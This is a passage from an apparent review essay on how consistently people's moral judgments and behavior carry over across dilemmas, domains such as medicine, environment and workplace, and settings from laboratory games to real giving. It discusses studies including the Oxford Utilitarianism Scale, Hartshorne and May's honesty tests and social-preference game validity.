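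People's new judgments often didn't last, which suggests that many reversals didn't come from thinking the matter over. People who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two rounds had more than seven times the odds of reversing on it in the third, compared with those who hadn't. Only 16% of participants reported that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse than anyone else. A simpler explanation is that some people find a dilemma almost evenly balanced, so small things change their judgment.

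Rehren expected sacrificial dilemmas to produce less stable answers than other moral questions, because philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard. He compared them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire items that ask for agreement with a moral statement. He also compared them with a questionnaire that measures how far people endorse seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favors.

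| What people judged | Time between answers | Retest correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | About a week | 0.67 and 0.74 | 14% and 12% |
| Moral foundations statements | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 | 10 to 15% |
| Moral foundations statements | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 | 13 to 20% |
| Cooperation statements | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 | Not available |

Rehren concludes that the dilemmas aren't unusual, but the different gaps between answers make this less convincing. According to the table, people's agreement with a general moral statement was about as stable over two and a half years as their judgment of a dilemma was over one week. If the gaps had been equal, the dilemma judgments might well have been less stable than the agreement with general statements. But other researchers who repeated the foundations questionnaire after about a month got correlations from 0.46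 to 0.82, so differences between samples may matter more than the kind of question.

### Consistency that depends on the procedure

In all of these experiments, people answered the same sort of question in the same format each time. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments that changed the format. Participants compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. They favored the direct killing more often in a matching task, where people adjust one option until it seems as good as the other, than when they chose between the two or rated them. A predictor who had learned someone's preferences from ratings could therefore be wrong about which option that person would favor in a matching task, even though the facts of the case were the same.

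People also judge dilemmas differently when they see them side by side. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man when they see each case alone, and a common explanation is that they care whether the death is intended or a side effect. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, participants who considered the two cases together rejected that distinction and judged the cases more consistently. A long series of similar dilemmas gives people many chances to make such comparisons. Some of the consistency in Helzer's long series may therefore have come from participants noticing the pattern and sticking to a policy, which they couldn't do if they faced only one such choice in a year.

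People can also pick up a new policy quickly. In the two experiments of *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants learned unfamiliar moral rules from corrective feedback on their decisions. Their preferences then shifted toward the new rules when those rules led to utilitarian choices. A high retest correlation therefore shows only how stable people's preferences are without such training between tests.

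### Harming for the greater good and caring about strangers

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who would push the man off the footbridge also tend to give generously to distant strangers. Pushing him seems to put the greater good first, and we might expect someone with that general outlook to be generous too.

Kahane and colleagues distinguish two ways in which utilitarians depart from ordinary morality. Utilitarians think everyone's well-being counts equally, however far away the person is (impartial beneficence). They also think it is right to harm an innocent person whenever this produces more good overall (instrumental harm). Trolley dilemmas mostly measure instrumental harm.

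To measure impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, the researchers collected 94 statements and had 11 philosophers review them, including the utilitarian Peter Singer. They then asked 960 people how much they agreed with the 77 statements they kept. The final Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine items. One of the five on impartial beneficence is about giving a kidney to someone with kidney failure, on the grounds that we need only one to be healthy. Of the four on instrumental harm, one is about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, and another is about innocent people dying as collateral damage.

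The two parts of the scale correlated at only 0.14. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports a correlation of 0.13 in a much larger survey. Someone who knew only that a person was unusually willing to harm one person for the sake of many could correctly guess whether that person was above or below the median on impartial beneficence about 54% of the time.

The low correlation is partly due to how Kahane and colleagues built the scale. They wanted two clean factors, and they dropped one statement about instrumental harm partly because it also involved impartiality. Keeping statements like that would have made the two scores more closely correlated. But a single factor fitted the answers very badly, and the two scores also correlate differently with other traits. People with more empathy, and people who identified with humanity as a whole, tended to score higher on impartial beneficence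 and lower on instrumental harm. People with more mild psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence.

| Correlation with | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Accepting the sacrifice in three up-close dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.21 |
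| Accepting it in the impersonal trolley dilemma | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accepting it in the personal trolley dilemma | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The first two rows come from Kahane and colleagues' survey of 282 people, and the last two from the COVID-19 survey. People who scored high on either part of the scale were somewhat more likely to accept a sacrifice. The difference between 0.32 and 0.21 in the smaller sample could easily be due to chance, but based on the larger sample, instrumental harm is almost certainly the better predictor.

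The left-hand column shows that people's views on torture, war and political oppression are related to what they would do in the footbridge dilemma, even though the subjects are very different. A willingness to harm a few people for the sake of many seems to carry over from one subject to another, though only modestly.

Among moral philosophers, Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts were closely associated. Philosophers may have worked out that both follow from one principle, or people who already hold both views may be drawn to utilitarianism. The association resembles the pattern in political surveys, where opinions are most strongly correlated among people who know a lot about politics. A stranger could infer much more from a utilitarian philosopher's answer about the footbridge than from Ruth's.

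### What a sacrifice reveals about motives

In 2018, the psychologist Paul Conway and three colleagues defended the dilemmas, arguing that accepting a sacrifice at least partly reflects concern for the greater good. According to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, part of their evidence was that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their outcomes, endorsed sacrificial harm more often than philosophers who put duties or virtues first. But the symposium piece warns against assuming that other people endorse it for the same reasons as the philosophers.

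The rest of their case relied on process dissociation, a method that Conway and Bertram Gawronski had adapted for moral dilemmas in 2013. It addresses an obvious problem. One person may push the man because five lives matter a great deal to them, and another because killing doesn't bother them much. To tell these people apart, researchers add dilemmas in which the harm would do less good than it costs. They assume that a person follows the outcomes with probability U and, when not doing so, rejects the harm with probability D. If the harm isn't worth it, both tendencies lead the person to reject it. If it is worth it, only the second does. So

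U = P(reject harm that isn't worth it) − P(reject harm that is)

D = P(reject harm that is worth it) / (1 − U)

Suppose Omar and Jan each reject half of the sacrifices that would save more lives. Omar also rejects 90% of the harms that aren't worth it, while Jan rejects only 50%. Omar's U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and his D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Jan's U is 0 and his D is 0.5. Omar cares about outcomes and strongly dislikes doing harm, while Jan doesn't respond to outcomes and only moderately dislikes doing harm. A researcher who counted only how many beneficial sacrifices each man accepts would give them the same score.

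Conway and Kahane can therefore both be right about much of this. Concern for outcomes may be one cause of sacrificial judgments, even though we can learn little from those judgments about how much a person cares for distant strangers. Omar's U and D would be more useful for prediction than his overall score. We might expect his concern for outcomes to affect how he would divide a hospital budget, where nobody has to push anyone, but a separate experiment would have to confirm this.

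### Changing what is at stake

Bartels's later experiments came closer to comparing domains. He gave 48 students seven problems in which an official could either cause a loss to prevent a larger one or do nothing. For example, a vaccine would kill 480 children, but 600 would die without it. Other problems involved fish, trees, jobs and the poor. Bartels also asked which of these things the students would never harm, whatever the benefit, to identify each student's protected values.

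| What was at stake | Students with a protected value | Approval of acting, without one | Approval of acting, with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 52% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| The poor | 44% | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Trees | 40% | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Fish | 25% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jobs | 19% | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Students rated their approval from 1 to 8. In all seven problems, those with a protected value approved less of the official who acted than those without one did, although the differences for trees and jobs were small enough to be due to chance. The two groups differed little in their opinion of an official who did nothing.

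Intuitive thinkers showed the largest gap between problems where they had a protected value and problems where they didn't, and the gap had a correlation of −0.54 with a measure of deliberative thinking. So a general trait helped predict how strongly a protected value would affect a student's judgments, although the values depended on what was at stake.

About two months later, 32 of the students returned and saw both officials' decisions together. This time they clearly preferred the official who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. People hold much less firmly to "never" when they can see that the alternative to 600 deaths is 480. Anyone who had only the students' first answers would have underestimated how willing they were to compromise.

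These comparisons are of averages, so they don't show whether the students most in favor of the vaccine were also most in favor of opening a dam that would save some fish and kill others. They suggest that a student's attitude to the particular thing at stake affects their choice, and that the way the choice is presented can affect it more.

### Textbook dilemmas and people's own

Kohlberg thought that a person reasons at the same stage about every subject, and his test seemed to support this. Across its nine hypothetical dilemmas, 91% of people reasoned at a single stage or at two neighboring ones. *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, Wark's doctoral thesis (1996), describes what happened when she and the psychologist Dennis Krebs added dilemmas from people's lives.

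Researchers asked people to judge Kohlberg's dilemmas, a real moral issue that didn't affect them personally, such as capital punishment, and a dilemma they had faced themselves. People reasoned between the third and fourth of Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, or higher, when they judged his dilemmas and the impersonal issues. They reasoned at the third stage, where people think about relationships and being good in others' eyes, when their own dilemma was about helping someone. When they discussed temptations and wrongdoing in their own lives, they mostly reasoned at the second stage or between the second and third, where self-interest and fair exchange count for more.

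Wark and Krebs used a nine-point scale that includes the steps between stages, and 85% of people covered three to six points of it. This is partly compatible with Kohlberg's 91%, because someone who goes from the second stage to the third covers three points but uses only neighboring stages. The quarter of people who covered five points or more are a problem for Kohlberg, because their reasoning varied by at least two full stages.

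Wark then looked at the kinds of reasons people give. The psychologist Carol Gilligan had argued that people tend to see moral problems as matters of either care or justice. Wark gave 30 students a dilemma about helping, one about wrongdoing and one about social pressure, along with Kohlberg's, and scored their reasons on a five-point scale from justice to care. Nobody got the same score on all four, and only two students had scores within one point of each other. The students mostly talked about care when deciding whether to help, and about justice when deciding whether to do wrong.

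So we can't tell from someone's stage or favorite kind of reason how they will think about a different type of problem. But people might still have kept their rank relative to one another, if everyone's stage dropped by about the same amount between Kohlberg's cases and their own temptations. Wark and Krebs's result is therefore strong evidence against Kohlberg's claim that people reason the same way everywhere, but much weaker evidence that their reasoning in one situation is useless for predicting their reasoning in another.

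### Predicting outside the family of dilemmas

A researcher who wants to know more about Ruth could give her more trolley problems. This would help predict her answers to further trolley problems, but it would do little to predict her other moral views. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that any two dilemma answers correlate at 0.30 and that each correlates at 0.15 with people's views on a hospital policy. With one dilemma, the researcher will correctly guess someone's side on the policy 55% of the time. With 32 dilemmas, the correlation with the policy rises to 0.26 and the rate of correct guesses to 58%. Adding more dilemmas could never push the correlation above 0.15 / √0.30, or about 0.27, because after a while they only measure the same tendency more precisely.

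A person's consistency within one family of dilemmas therefore doesn't justify predictions about other questions without separate evidence that those questions draw on the same tendency. The stories in these experiments are set in hospitals, in chemical plants and on beaches, but the choice is always between one life and several, and we can learn little about people's concern for strangers from their willingness to sacrifice the one. The type of choice in a new case may matter more for prediction than the part of life it comes from.

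On that view, Ruth's answers about trolleys might be somewhat useful for predicting her answer to the workplace question, where two people would lose their jobs so that five others could have one. They would be less useful for the question about the wood, because nobody there has to be harmed to save anyone.

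## Comparisons of medical, environmental and workplace judgments

If the type of choice matters more than the domain, people should answer fairly consistently when the same type of choice is set in a hospital, an office or a forest. A few researchers have tested this by comparing the same people's answers across domains. None of the studies below covers medicine, the environment and the workplace together. They compare two domains at a time, and sometimes one of the two is money.

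Some of these researchers report only how the average changed between domains, which doesn't show whether people kept their rank.

### A doctor's patient and an employer's office

The psychologist Georg Lind designed a test that gives each person one medical dilemma and one workplace dilemma. In the medical story, a doctor ends the life of a patient with incurable cancer who has asked to die. In the workplace story, workers suspect that their company listens in on private conversations and fires people because of what it hears. They can't take legal action without proof, so they break into the company's offices and take tapes of the conversations.

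The Moral Competence Test is meant to measure an ability rather than a preference. Lind's *Moral competence and the democratic way of living* describes two parts of moral competence: judging and acting by one's own moral principles, and settling conflicts by discussion instead of violence or power. The test measures whether people can recognize a good argument even when it opposes their own position.

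For each story, participants first rate how right or wrong the character's action was. They then rate six arguments for the action and six against it on a scale from −4 to +4. Each side has one argument from each of Kohlberg's six stages. The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that is associated with the stage of the argument. Here is a simplified example with made-up ratings, in which each side has only one good argument and one poor one.

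| | Good, for | Good, against | Poor, for | Poor, against | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 100 |
| Omar | +4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 50 |
| Jan | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Ruth responds only to the quality of the arguments, and Jan only to which side they support. Omar responds equally to both.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Huddersfield, *An Investigation into the Role of Professional Affiliation*, Owen (2019) gave the test to 247 students, 118 healthcare professionals and about 150 people in other occupations, and calculated a separate C-score for each story.

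| Average C-score | Break-in | Mercy killing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals | 37 | 22 |
| Other professionals | 32 | 33 |
| Medical and healthcare students | 39 | 29 |
| Social science students | 36 | 29 |
| Business students | 29 | 36 |

Researchers call this kind of gap moral segmentation, and Barciszewska, Lind and Hemmerling have studied it in Polish medical education. The 15-point gap among Owen's healthcare professionals is far too large to be due to chance. The students' results are less clear. The four groups Owen compared, which also included art and design students, didn't differ significantly on either story. The social science students, who had no medical training, had a gap almost as large as the medical students'.

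Doctors and nurses may score low on the subject they know best only because they have a firm opinion about it, not because they reason badly. Someone who gave 12 ratings at random would score about 45 on a single story, on average, because each stage has only two arguments and the ratings for different stages would differ by chance. Real scores are probably lower mainly because people favor one side. The more strongly they favor it, the lower they score, even if they can still tell strong arguments from weak ones just as well.

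Owen's figures for the individual arguments support this explanation. On average, healthcare professionals rated the arguments against mercy killing 2.8 points higher than those in favor, while the difference was only 0.5 points among people in other occupations. Both groups rated the highest-stage argument in favor above the lowest-stage one, by 1.8 points among healthcare professionals and 2.2 among the others. So the groups differed much more in how strongly they favored one side than in how strongly they favored better arguments for the same side. However, these are group averages, and people in other occupations may have held equally strong opinions that canceled out. Checking this would require each person's ratings.

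Owen suggests that healthcare professionals answered as members of their profession. Euthanasia is illegal in the United Kingdom, and these professionals agreed especially strongly with the law-and-order argument against it. The two groups' judgments of the break-in hardly differed. If Owen is right, a person's job may help predict their opinion about a case from that job but be of little use in predicting their opinion of a break-in.

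The segmentation gap is a shift in people's average ratings of arguments. The correlation between the two verdicts, which Owen measured directly, is more useful for prediction. People who thought the workers were right to break in were somewhat more likely than others to think the doctor was right too. The correlation was 0.17 among students and 0.34 among professionals. Someone who knew a person's verdict on the break-in could correctly guess their side of the median on mercy killing about 55% of the time for students and 61% for professionals. The higher correlation among professionals can't result from combining healthcare workers with everyone else, because a difference between groups on only one of the two questions doesn't create a correlation.

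Each verdict is a single rating, so noise probably weakens the observed correlations. If these ratings are about as reliable as the single ratings of sacrificial dilemmas, the corrected correlations are about 0.26 and 0.52. But participants answered both questions on the same scale in one sitting, which may have made their answers look more alike. Both stories are also about breaking the law for a good cause, so the correlation may reflect how people feel about that, and might disappear if the workplace question were about wages.

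Owen also thinks that people with a strong opinion about one story tend to have a strong opinion about the other, because the strength of opinion on each story correlates with the total strength across both. But a total tends to correlate with its parts. Even if the two strengths were unrelated and varied equally, each would correlate with their sum at 0.71. The result therefore doesn't show whether someone who is adamant about euthanasia will be adamant about burglary.

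In 1990 the business ethicist James Weber found that managers generally reasoned at a lower stage about business dilemmas than about Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma. Like the drop that Wark found when students discussed their own temptations, this is a change in the average, so the managers who reasoned at the highest stage about Heinz may also have done so about business.

### How moral a value seems in a hospital and in a firm

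A person's preferences may also differ between domains because they don't see a value as equally moral in every setting. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* (Christen, Ineichen and Tanner, 2014) studied this in Zurich. Medical ethics textbooks often teach four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, not harming them, doing them good, and treating people justly. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who made these principles famous, think the principles come from a common morality that all morally serious people share. If so, they should seem highly moral wherever they apply.

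Christen and colleagues surveyed 317 people about values in medicine and 247 about values in business and finance. Most were students in those fields. They rated 14 values on several six-point scales, including one from moral to non-moral. Eight of the values were the same in both surveys.

Survey respondents rated avoiding harm about half a point less moral in medicine than in business. The researchers suggest that doctors have to harm people to help them, by cutting them open or injecting them, while someone who harms a client has no such excuse. Respondents rated respect and integrity equally moral in both domains. They rated loyalty 0.29 points less moral in medicine, although it was among the most moral values in both. The survey's examples of loyalty included not dismissing long-serving employees, which is what Ruth cares about in the workplace question.

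The same word can therefore have a different moral weight in a hospital than in a bank, as we would expect from Walzer's theory of separate spheres. But the two surveys had different participants, so some of the difference may be between medical students and economists rather than between medicine and business. For the same reason, the surveys can't show how closely a person's medical values correlate with their business values. Anyone who used them to argue that one is a weak guide to the other would be inferring this from averages.

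### Health, clean air and money

Economists have better data on whether people keep their rank, though about a preference that is only partly moral. Most people would rather have a benefit now than wait for it, and economists call the rate at which a benefit loses value with time the discount rate. In Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, the same people made such choices about money, the environment and health. The researchers used the formula

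V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the future benefit, D is the delay in years, and V is the immediate benefit that the person considers equally good. A larger k means less patience. In their second experiment, participants on average considered 12 weeks of better health now as good as 21.2 weeks in a year's time. That makes k about 0.77.

This experiment had 118 participants, recruited from places with some of the worst air in the United States. Besides choosing between gains, they chose between losses, such as being ill now or ill for longer next year. These are the correlations between their values of k in different domains.

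| Domains compared | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Health and air quality | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Health and money | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Air quality and money | 0.26 | 0.10 |

About 61% of people who were more impatient than the median for better health were also more impatient than the median for cleaner air. For worse health and dirtier air, the figure was 53%.

On average, people discounted cleaner air about as much as money, and they discounted better health considerably more than either. Despite the similar averages for air and money, people's discounting of gains in one predicted their discounting of gains in the other no better than it did for health and air, as the correlation was no higher.

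Whether people were choosing between gains or losses mattered more than the domain. When both choices were about gains or both were about losses, answers from different domains correlated at 0.26 on average. Answers about a gain and a loss in the same domain correlated at only 0.14. To predict how someone would feel about waiting for better health, it would be more useful to ask them about waiting for cleaner air than about postponing an illness.

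Earlier research seemed to show that the domain matters a great deal. The psychologist Gretchen Chapman found in the 1990s that people's discount rates correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 within a domain but at 0.1 to 0.4 between health and money. In *Temporal discounting and utility for health and money* (1996), she tested whether the low correlation was because twice as much health isn't worth twice as much to people, while twice as much money nearly is. She found that this difference didn't explain it.

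Unfamiliarity with illness doesn't seem to explain it either. *Familiarity and Time Preferences* asked people with migraine or inflammatory bowel disease about treatments for their own disorder, treatments for the other one, and money. Their choices about money were no more closely related to their choices about their own disorder than to their choices about the other.

Hardisty and Weber have a simpler explanation. The high correlations within a domain came from questions about the same situation with different amounts and delays. When researchers asked about two different situations that both involved better health, the correlation was only about 0.4, barely higher than the 0.35 between health and air. So prediction gets much worse when the situation changes, and changing the domain as well may not make it much worse. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups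 of people, but it suggests a serious risk in comparing domains. If two questions about forests are nearly identical and the question about kidneys is completely different, a researcher may blame the domain for a difference that two less similar forest questions would also have produced.

The exact correlations are also uncertain. In Hardisty and Weber's three experiments, the correlations between discounting of gains in money and in air quality were 0.68, 0.26 and 0.21, and the highest figure came from only 31 people. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the gains first discounted everything more. The researchers suspect participants were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers, which would raise the correlations.

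It's also unclear how much this has to do with morality. The researchers asked participants in their first experiment to consider only their personal preference about the environment, and somebody who wants to get over an illness quickly isn't making a moral judgment. When participants in the third experiment described their thoughts, some mentioned earning interest, and others worried that a clean-air program might never start. Discounting becomes a moral matter when the people who wait aren't the ones who benefit now, for example if a town cuts down a wood that its residents' grandchildren would have enjoyed.

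Moral views probably did affect some of the answers. In a preliminary survey of 180 people, those who thought nobody should trade air quality for money valued changes in it three to four times as highly as those who saw nothing wrong with such trades. Many people have similar protected values for forests. The kind of environmental benefit matters too. Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains*, found that people discounted the benefits of using the environment more than they discounted money, but discounted the value of its existence about as much as money. If Ruth wants the wood to be there even though she never walks in it, her patience about parks may be a poor guide to her preferences about the wood.

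### Fair shares of health, income and nature

How much someone would give up to make a society more equal is much more clearly a moral preference. Economists usually measure it with a number, ε, which they call inequality aversion. Under the most common formula, if one group has half as much income as another, an extra dollar for the poorer group counts 2^ε times as much as an extra dollar for the richer group. Someone with an ε of 0 cares only about total income, while someone with an ε of 1 counts the poorer group's dollar twice as much, and someone with an ε of 3 counts it eight times as much. The same formula works for years of healthy life, so researchers can compare aversion to health inequality and aversion to income inequality on one scale.

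Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, asked people in Ontario to choose between policies for an imaginary country where they would never live. One policy produced a more equal distribution, and the other produced a higher average with more inequality. On average, participants were more averse to inequality in income than in health. But nearly half had very low aversion to inequality in health and nearly half had very high aversion, so the average for health describes hardly anyone.

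The researchers asked everyone about income, health and the two combined, so the survey could have shown whether the people who most wanted equal incomes also most wanted equal health. However, the order of the questions affected the answers, and the researchers therefore analyzed only each person's first answer. That was a sensible way to compare averages, but it means the published comparison is between different people and includes no correlation between domains.

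Economists use the term "specific egalitarianism" for the idea, discussed by James Tobin in 1970, that people object more to inequality in some goods than in others. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, tested this idea with representative surveys in England and found that average inequality aversion differed between health and income. They also found that people's attitude to risk, and how much control they think they have over their lives, help explain inequality aversion in both domains. If either trait affects both aversions in the same direction, we would expect some positive correlation between them. However, we are inferring this correlation from its possible causes, and other influences on each aversion could strengthen or weaken it.

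People's aversion to inequality can also change over time. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, average inequality aversion in the United Kingdom rose by 17.3% for health and 8.8% for income between 2016 and 2020. The pandemic may have made nearly everyone a little more egalitarian, or it may have changed some people's views completely and left others' unchanged. A person's 2016 answer would still be a good guide to how their aversion ranked against other people's in 2020 in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

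Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, measured inequality aversion with questions about air pollution, recreational forests and soil fertility. It averaged 2.9 when people compared places at the same time, 2.0 when they compared different times and the environment was getting worse, and 1.4 when it was getting better. At these averages, people gave an improvement for a group with half as good an environment about 7.5 times as much weight as the same improvement for the better-off group when both lived at the same time, but only 2.6 times as much when the better-off group would live later. If a researcher compared answers about today's hospital patients with answers about future forests, a difference might therefore come from the timing rather than the domain.

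### Weighing nature against prosperity in different situations

Ruth's question about the wood involves a conflict between nature and money, and the details of such a conflict can change how much each matters to a person. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, tested this in two surveys of 225 and 284 residents of Victoria, British Columbia. The residents rated the importance of protecting the environment and of economic gain, first as general values and then in scenarios where the two conflicted. Heath varied whether the residents themselves stood to gain, what other people approved of, and how soon the environmental damage would happen.

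The same residents gave the two values different importance in different situations. The timing of the damage made the most difference, followed by self-interest. Other people's approval made the least difference and mattered only in the second survey, where residents had to imagine making the decision in public. Ruth's answer to a question about a wood in an anonymous questionnaire may therefore differ from the one she would give at a town meeting.

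Residents' general values still helped predict their ratings, and the more strongly someone held a value, the less the situation affected it. So people can respond differently to the same change of situation and still keep their rank. Suppose Ruth rates the environment's importance at 9 out of 10 when the damage is immediate, and Jan rates it at 6. If the damage is many years away, Ruth's rating drops to 8 and Jan's to 3. Jan's rating has changed three times as much, but Ruth still cares more about the environment. An average would show only a drop from 7.5 to 5.5, not the difference between their responses.

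Residents who cared little about either value were the most affected by the situation, while those who clearly preferred one held to it more steadily. Those who cared strongly about both mostly sided with the environment, although Heath had expected them to be torn and to pay close attention to the details. A general questionnaire should therefore predict some people's answers much better than others'. If Ruth strongly prefers nature to prosperity, a stranger can make a reasonable guess about whether she would accept felling a wood without knowing much about the town's plan. If she isn't very interested in either, the stranger would do better to find out when the felling starts and whether her own house will get the insulation.

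## Observed conduct across settings

Ruth can rate the environment at 9 out of 10 without giving anything up. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from answers like hers, about hospitals and woods that people don't control, and predictions that hold for these answers may not hold for what people do. Some researchers have therefore watched how people act when honesty or generosity means giving something up, to see whether those who behave well in one setting also behave well in another.

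### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

The classic work is *Studies in Deceit* (1928), by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May. They gave more than 8,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. In one type of classroom test, the researchers collected the children's papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key for the children to mark themselves. Any child who then changed an answer had cheated. In other tests, children did a take-home exercise they were supposed to finish without help, reported their own results in trials of strength, or handled a puzzle box containing coins they could pocket.

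In Hartshorne and May's studies of children's honesty, behavior in one kind of test had an average correlation of only about 0.23 with behavior in another. At that correlation, a child who cheated more than the median child in the classroom would also cheat more than the median child at a party about 57% of the time. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty isn't a single trait and that children are honest or dishonest in particular situations.

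Many children did behave consistently in similar situations. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test about six months later. But knowing whether a child copied was little help in predicting whether the child would take the coins.

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's correlations and concluded that they had understated how consistently children behave. Using the more reliable tests, he found a common factor that accounted for roughly 35 to 43% of the variation. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.23 between tests. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23, the largest common factor accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6, or 36% of the variation. Even if they don't correlate at all, it accounts for 17%, because each test makes up a sixth of the total. Burton thought that children differ in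 a general tendency to resist temptation, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that we can't sort them into the honest and the dishonest.

### Averaging over many acts

In a 1979 paper subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time", the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that researchers relied too heavily on single acts. People's behavior on one day was often a poor guide to their behavior on another, but his averages of it became very stable as he included more days.

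We can apply his argument to the schoolchildren. Suppose that any two tests correlate at 0.23.

| What the observer has seen | What the observer predicts | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | One other test | 0.23 | 57% |
| Nine tests | One other test | 0.41 | 63% |
| An unlimited number of tests | One other test | 0.48 | 66% |
| Nine tests | The average of nine other tests | 0.73 | 76% |

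Epstein's argument helps a headmaster who wants to predict which pupils will be the most honest over the whole year, because the last row covers his case. The stranger who wants to predict what Ruth will do about one particular wood has to rely on the rows above it, where the argument doesn't help.

The nine tests also have to come from different settings. Watching a child with an answer key nine times would measure one habit very precisely, but the average would still be a mediocre predictor of stealing. Giving Ruth more trolley problems would have the same limitation.

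### Cooperation in games for money

Economists observe conduct in the laboratory by having people play simple games for real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. In the public goods game, everyone chooses how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players.

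In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others. They called this general inclination to give something up to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype". Decisions made about four months apart were as closely related as decisions made together. In one of their experiments, 576 people also played games in which they could pay to punish others, and the willingness to punish was separate from the willingness to cooperate.

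*Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) found the same kind of positive correlation among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Those who cooperated more were also more likely to make deontological judgments in moral dilemmas, which usually means refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. This is a rare direct link between what people do and what they judge to be right. It also fits Kahane and his colleagues' finding that willingness to harm one person for the sake of many has little to do with generosity.

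The games have much in common, however. A person sits at a computer, knows nothing about the other players, and decides how much of the experimenter's money to keep. "Domain general" in this research means general across such games, which is a much narrower claim than general across hospitals, forests and offices.

### From the laboratory to the street

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, studied 363 people in London, who came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins, and a research assistant approached them with a request as they left.

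Some participants met a man who needed help carrying two boxes downstairs, and 88% of them helped. Others met a man who asked to borrow their phone, and 70% lent it. The rest met someone collecting money. Of those asked to give to a children's charity, 58% donated, compared with 50% for the laboratory's own research fund and 33% for an environmental charity.

People were fairly consistent within the laboratory. Two thirds of the correlations between decisions in the games were statistically significant, and an eighth were above 0.4. But only one of the 48 correlations between the games and situations outside the laboratory was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The games predicted answers to the questionnaire about past behavior slightly better, though none of those correlations exceeded 0.2.

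Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, so any single comparison is weak evidence. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would produce a significant result only about one time in six. If all 48 true correlations had been that high, we would still expect about eight significant results. The comparisons overlap too much for an exact test, but these games were probably very poor predictors of these particular acts.

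*On the external validity of social preference games* (2019) includes both an experiment and a meta-analysis of other studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that about 40% of the published correlations in the meta-analysis between games and conduct outside the laboratory were significant, and that the average was 0.14. With a correlation of that size, knowing whether a person is above or below the median in a game lets you guess their side of the median outside the laboratory correctly 54% of the time. The true average may be lower, because researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results.

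Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to find out what was going wrong. They created four versions of the dictator game, each a little more like real charitable giving than the last, and had each student play one or two of them with about €5. A few days later the students collected €15 for taking part and walked through a university square, where a woman with a bucket asked them to donate to a charity. A few weeks later they got an apparently unrelated email with a link to volunteering opportunities, and the researchers recorded how far each student explored them.

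| Version of the game | Correlation with donating in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing money with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Sharing it with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, after earning the money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, handing the money to a collector in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The game became a good predictor of donations once students had to give away money they had earned by typing out strings of letters and numbers. By the last version, the game was almost the same as the donation it was supposed to predict. Students worked for money and then met a woman collecting for charity with a bucket, and a few days later they did the same with a different charity. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore close to a retest correlation, and about as high as the retest correlations for sacrificial dilemmas.

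None of this helped predict who would be interested in volunteering. Across the 366 students with complete records, donating in the square and looking into volunteering were almost uncorrelated (0.02), even though both concern charity and so belong to the same domain by most definitions.

Noise can explain only part of this. More than 60% of the students never clicked the link, and some of them may not have read the email. But the correlation of 0.02 stays close to zero after any plausible correction for reliability. A better explanation is that donating in the square meant giving a little money immediately, in front of another person, while volunteering meant giving hours of time later. Conscientious students, for example, donated slightly less than others in the square but were slightly more interested in volunteering.

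### Listening in on daily life
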